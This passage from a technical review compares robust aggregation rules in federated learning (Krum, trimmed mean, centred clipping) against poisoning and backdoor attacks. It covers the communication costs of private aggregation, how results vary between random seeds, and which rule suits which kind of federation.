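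Computing the distances still takes a lot of time and data transfer. In the private FLAME round that took four hours, the servers also exchanged over 17 terabytes of data. Zhang and colleagues shortened each update from 11 million numbers to 2,332 before measuring distances, which cut the round to a little over two minutes and the traffic to under four gigabytes. Both servers know the random matrix of +1s and −1s used to shorten the updates, so this step needs only additions and subtractions.

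Distance-based rules can require more communication than dimension-based rules when updates are kept private. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), which uses a different kind of encryption, a round with ten clients and 100,000 parameters required 0.110 gigabytes of communication for Krum, 0.061 for the trimmed mean and 0.005 for a length check. The gap between Krum and the trimmed mean probably widens in rounds with more clients, because the number of distances grows faster than the work of sorting.

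It is harder to protect privacy and handle differences in clients' data together than to do either alone. Egger and Bitar (2025) point out in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that earlier defences built on secure aggregation work when clients hold similar data but fail when they don't.

### What side-by-side comparisons can show

In recent comparisons, the best rule depended on the attack. In *PoCQ* (2026), four of 20 participants were malicious and the data was non-IID. Plain averaging had the highest accuracy under A Little Is Enough and another attack that stays close to honest updates, because rejecting honest updates lowered accuracy more than the attacks did. Krum's accuracy averaged only 46%. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* also reports that averaging was competitive under A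 Little Is Enough, although it collapsed under several other attacks.

Small differences in these comparisons may be due to chance. A random seed fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the starting model and the order of the examples. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of backdoors in systems that detect network intrusions, found that results varied between seeds by 0.10 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a pilot with three seeds, one defence appeared to have a large advantage on one dataset, but the advantage disappeared with six seeds. On another dataset, undefended averaging seemed to resist the backdoor only because the model was poor at the task.

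Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 0.10. With one independent run of each rule, the difference between two rules has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. With six runs each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 0.06, and the same gap would be convincing. Three repeats are sometimes enough. In *LiBRA*, the repeats differed by more than five points in only three of 108 combinations, all of them backdoor tests on CIFAR-10.

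Results also depend on which rounds are reported. *LiBRA* averages the last ten rounds, which captures a late collapse. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) uses five seeds for its main comparison of attacks and rules, but reports the best of 50 rounds, chosen on the test data, which can hide a collapse. Its larger federation has six clients so that the server can run Krum with f = 2, although Krum's original guarantee requires seven.

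Coding errors can also distort comparisons. *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, found that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their reported success.

### Which choice fits which federation

- In a network of millions of phones where the main worry is an attack on overall accuracy, the server can average updates after capping their length. This costs little accuracy and remains affordable when the updates are encrypted.
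- Uncapped averaging is reasonable when trusted software or hardware computes the gradients, so that clients can corrupt only their labels, and honest clients' data differ greatly.
- If the clients hold similar data and a noticeable minority may be malicious, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum is a good choice, because dropping a few honest updates then costs little.
- For a handful of institutions with different data, centred clipping with equal votes has the best evidence behind it, provided the server can tune the radius. Krum and Bulyan often need more clients than such a group has.
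- If a backdoor would be dangerous, neither averaging nor a length cap is enough. Krum may block one, but where rare patients matter, the server also needs trusted data that includes them.
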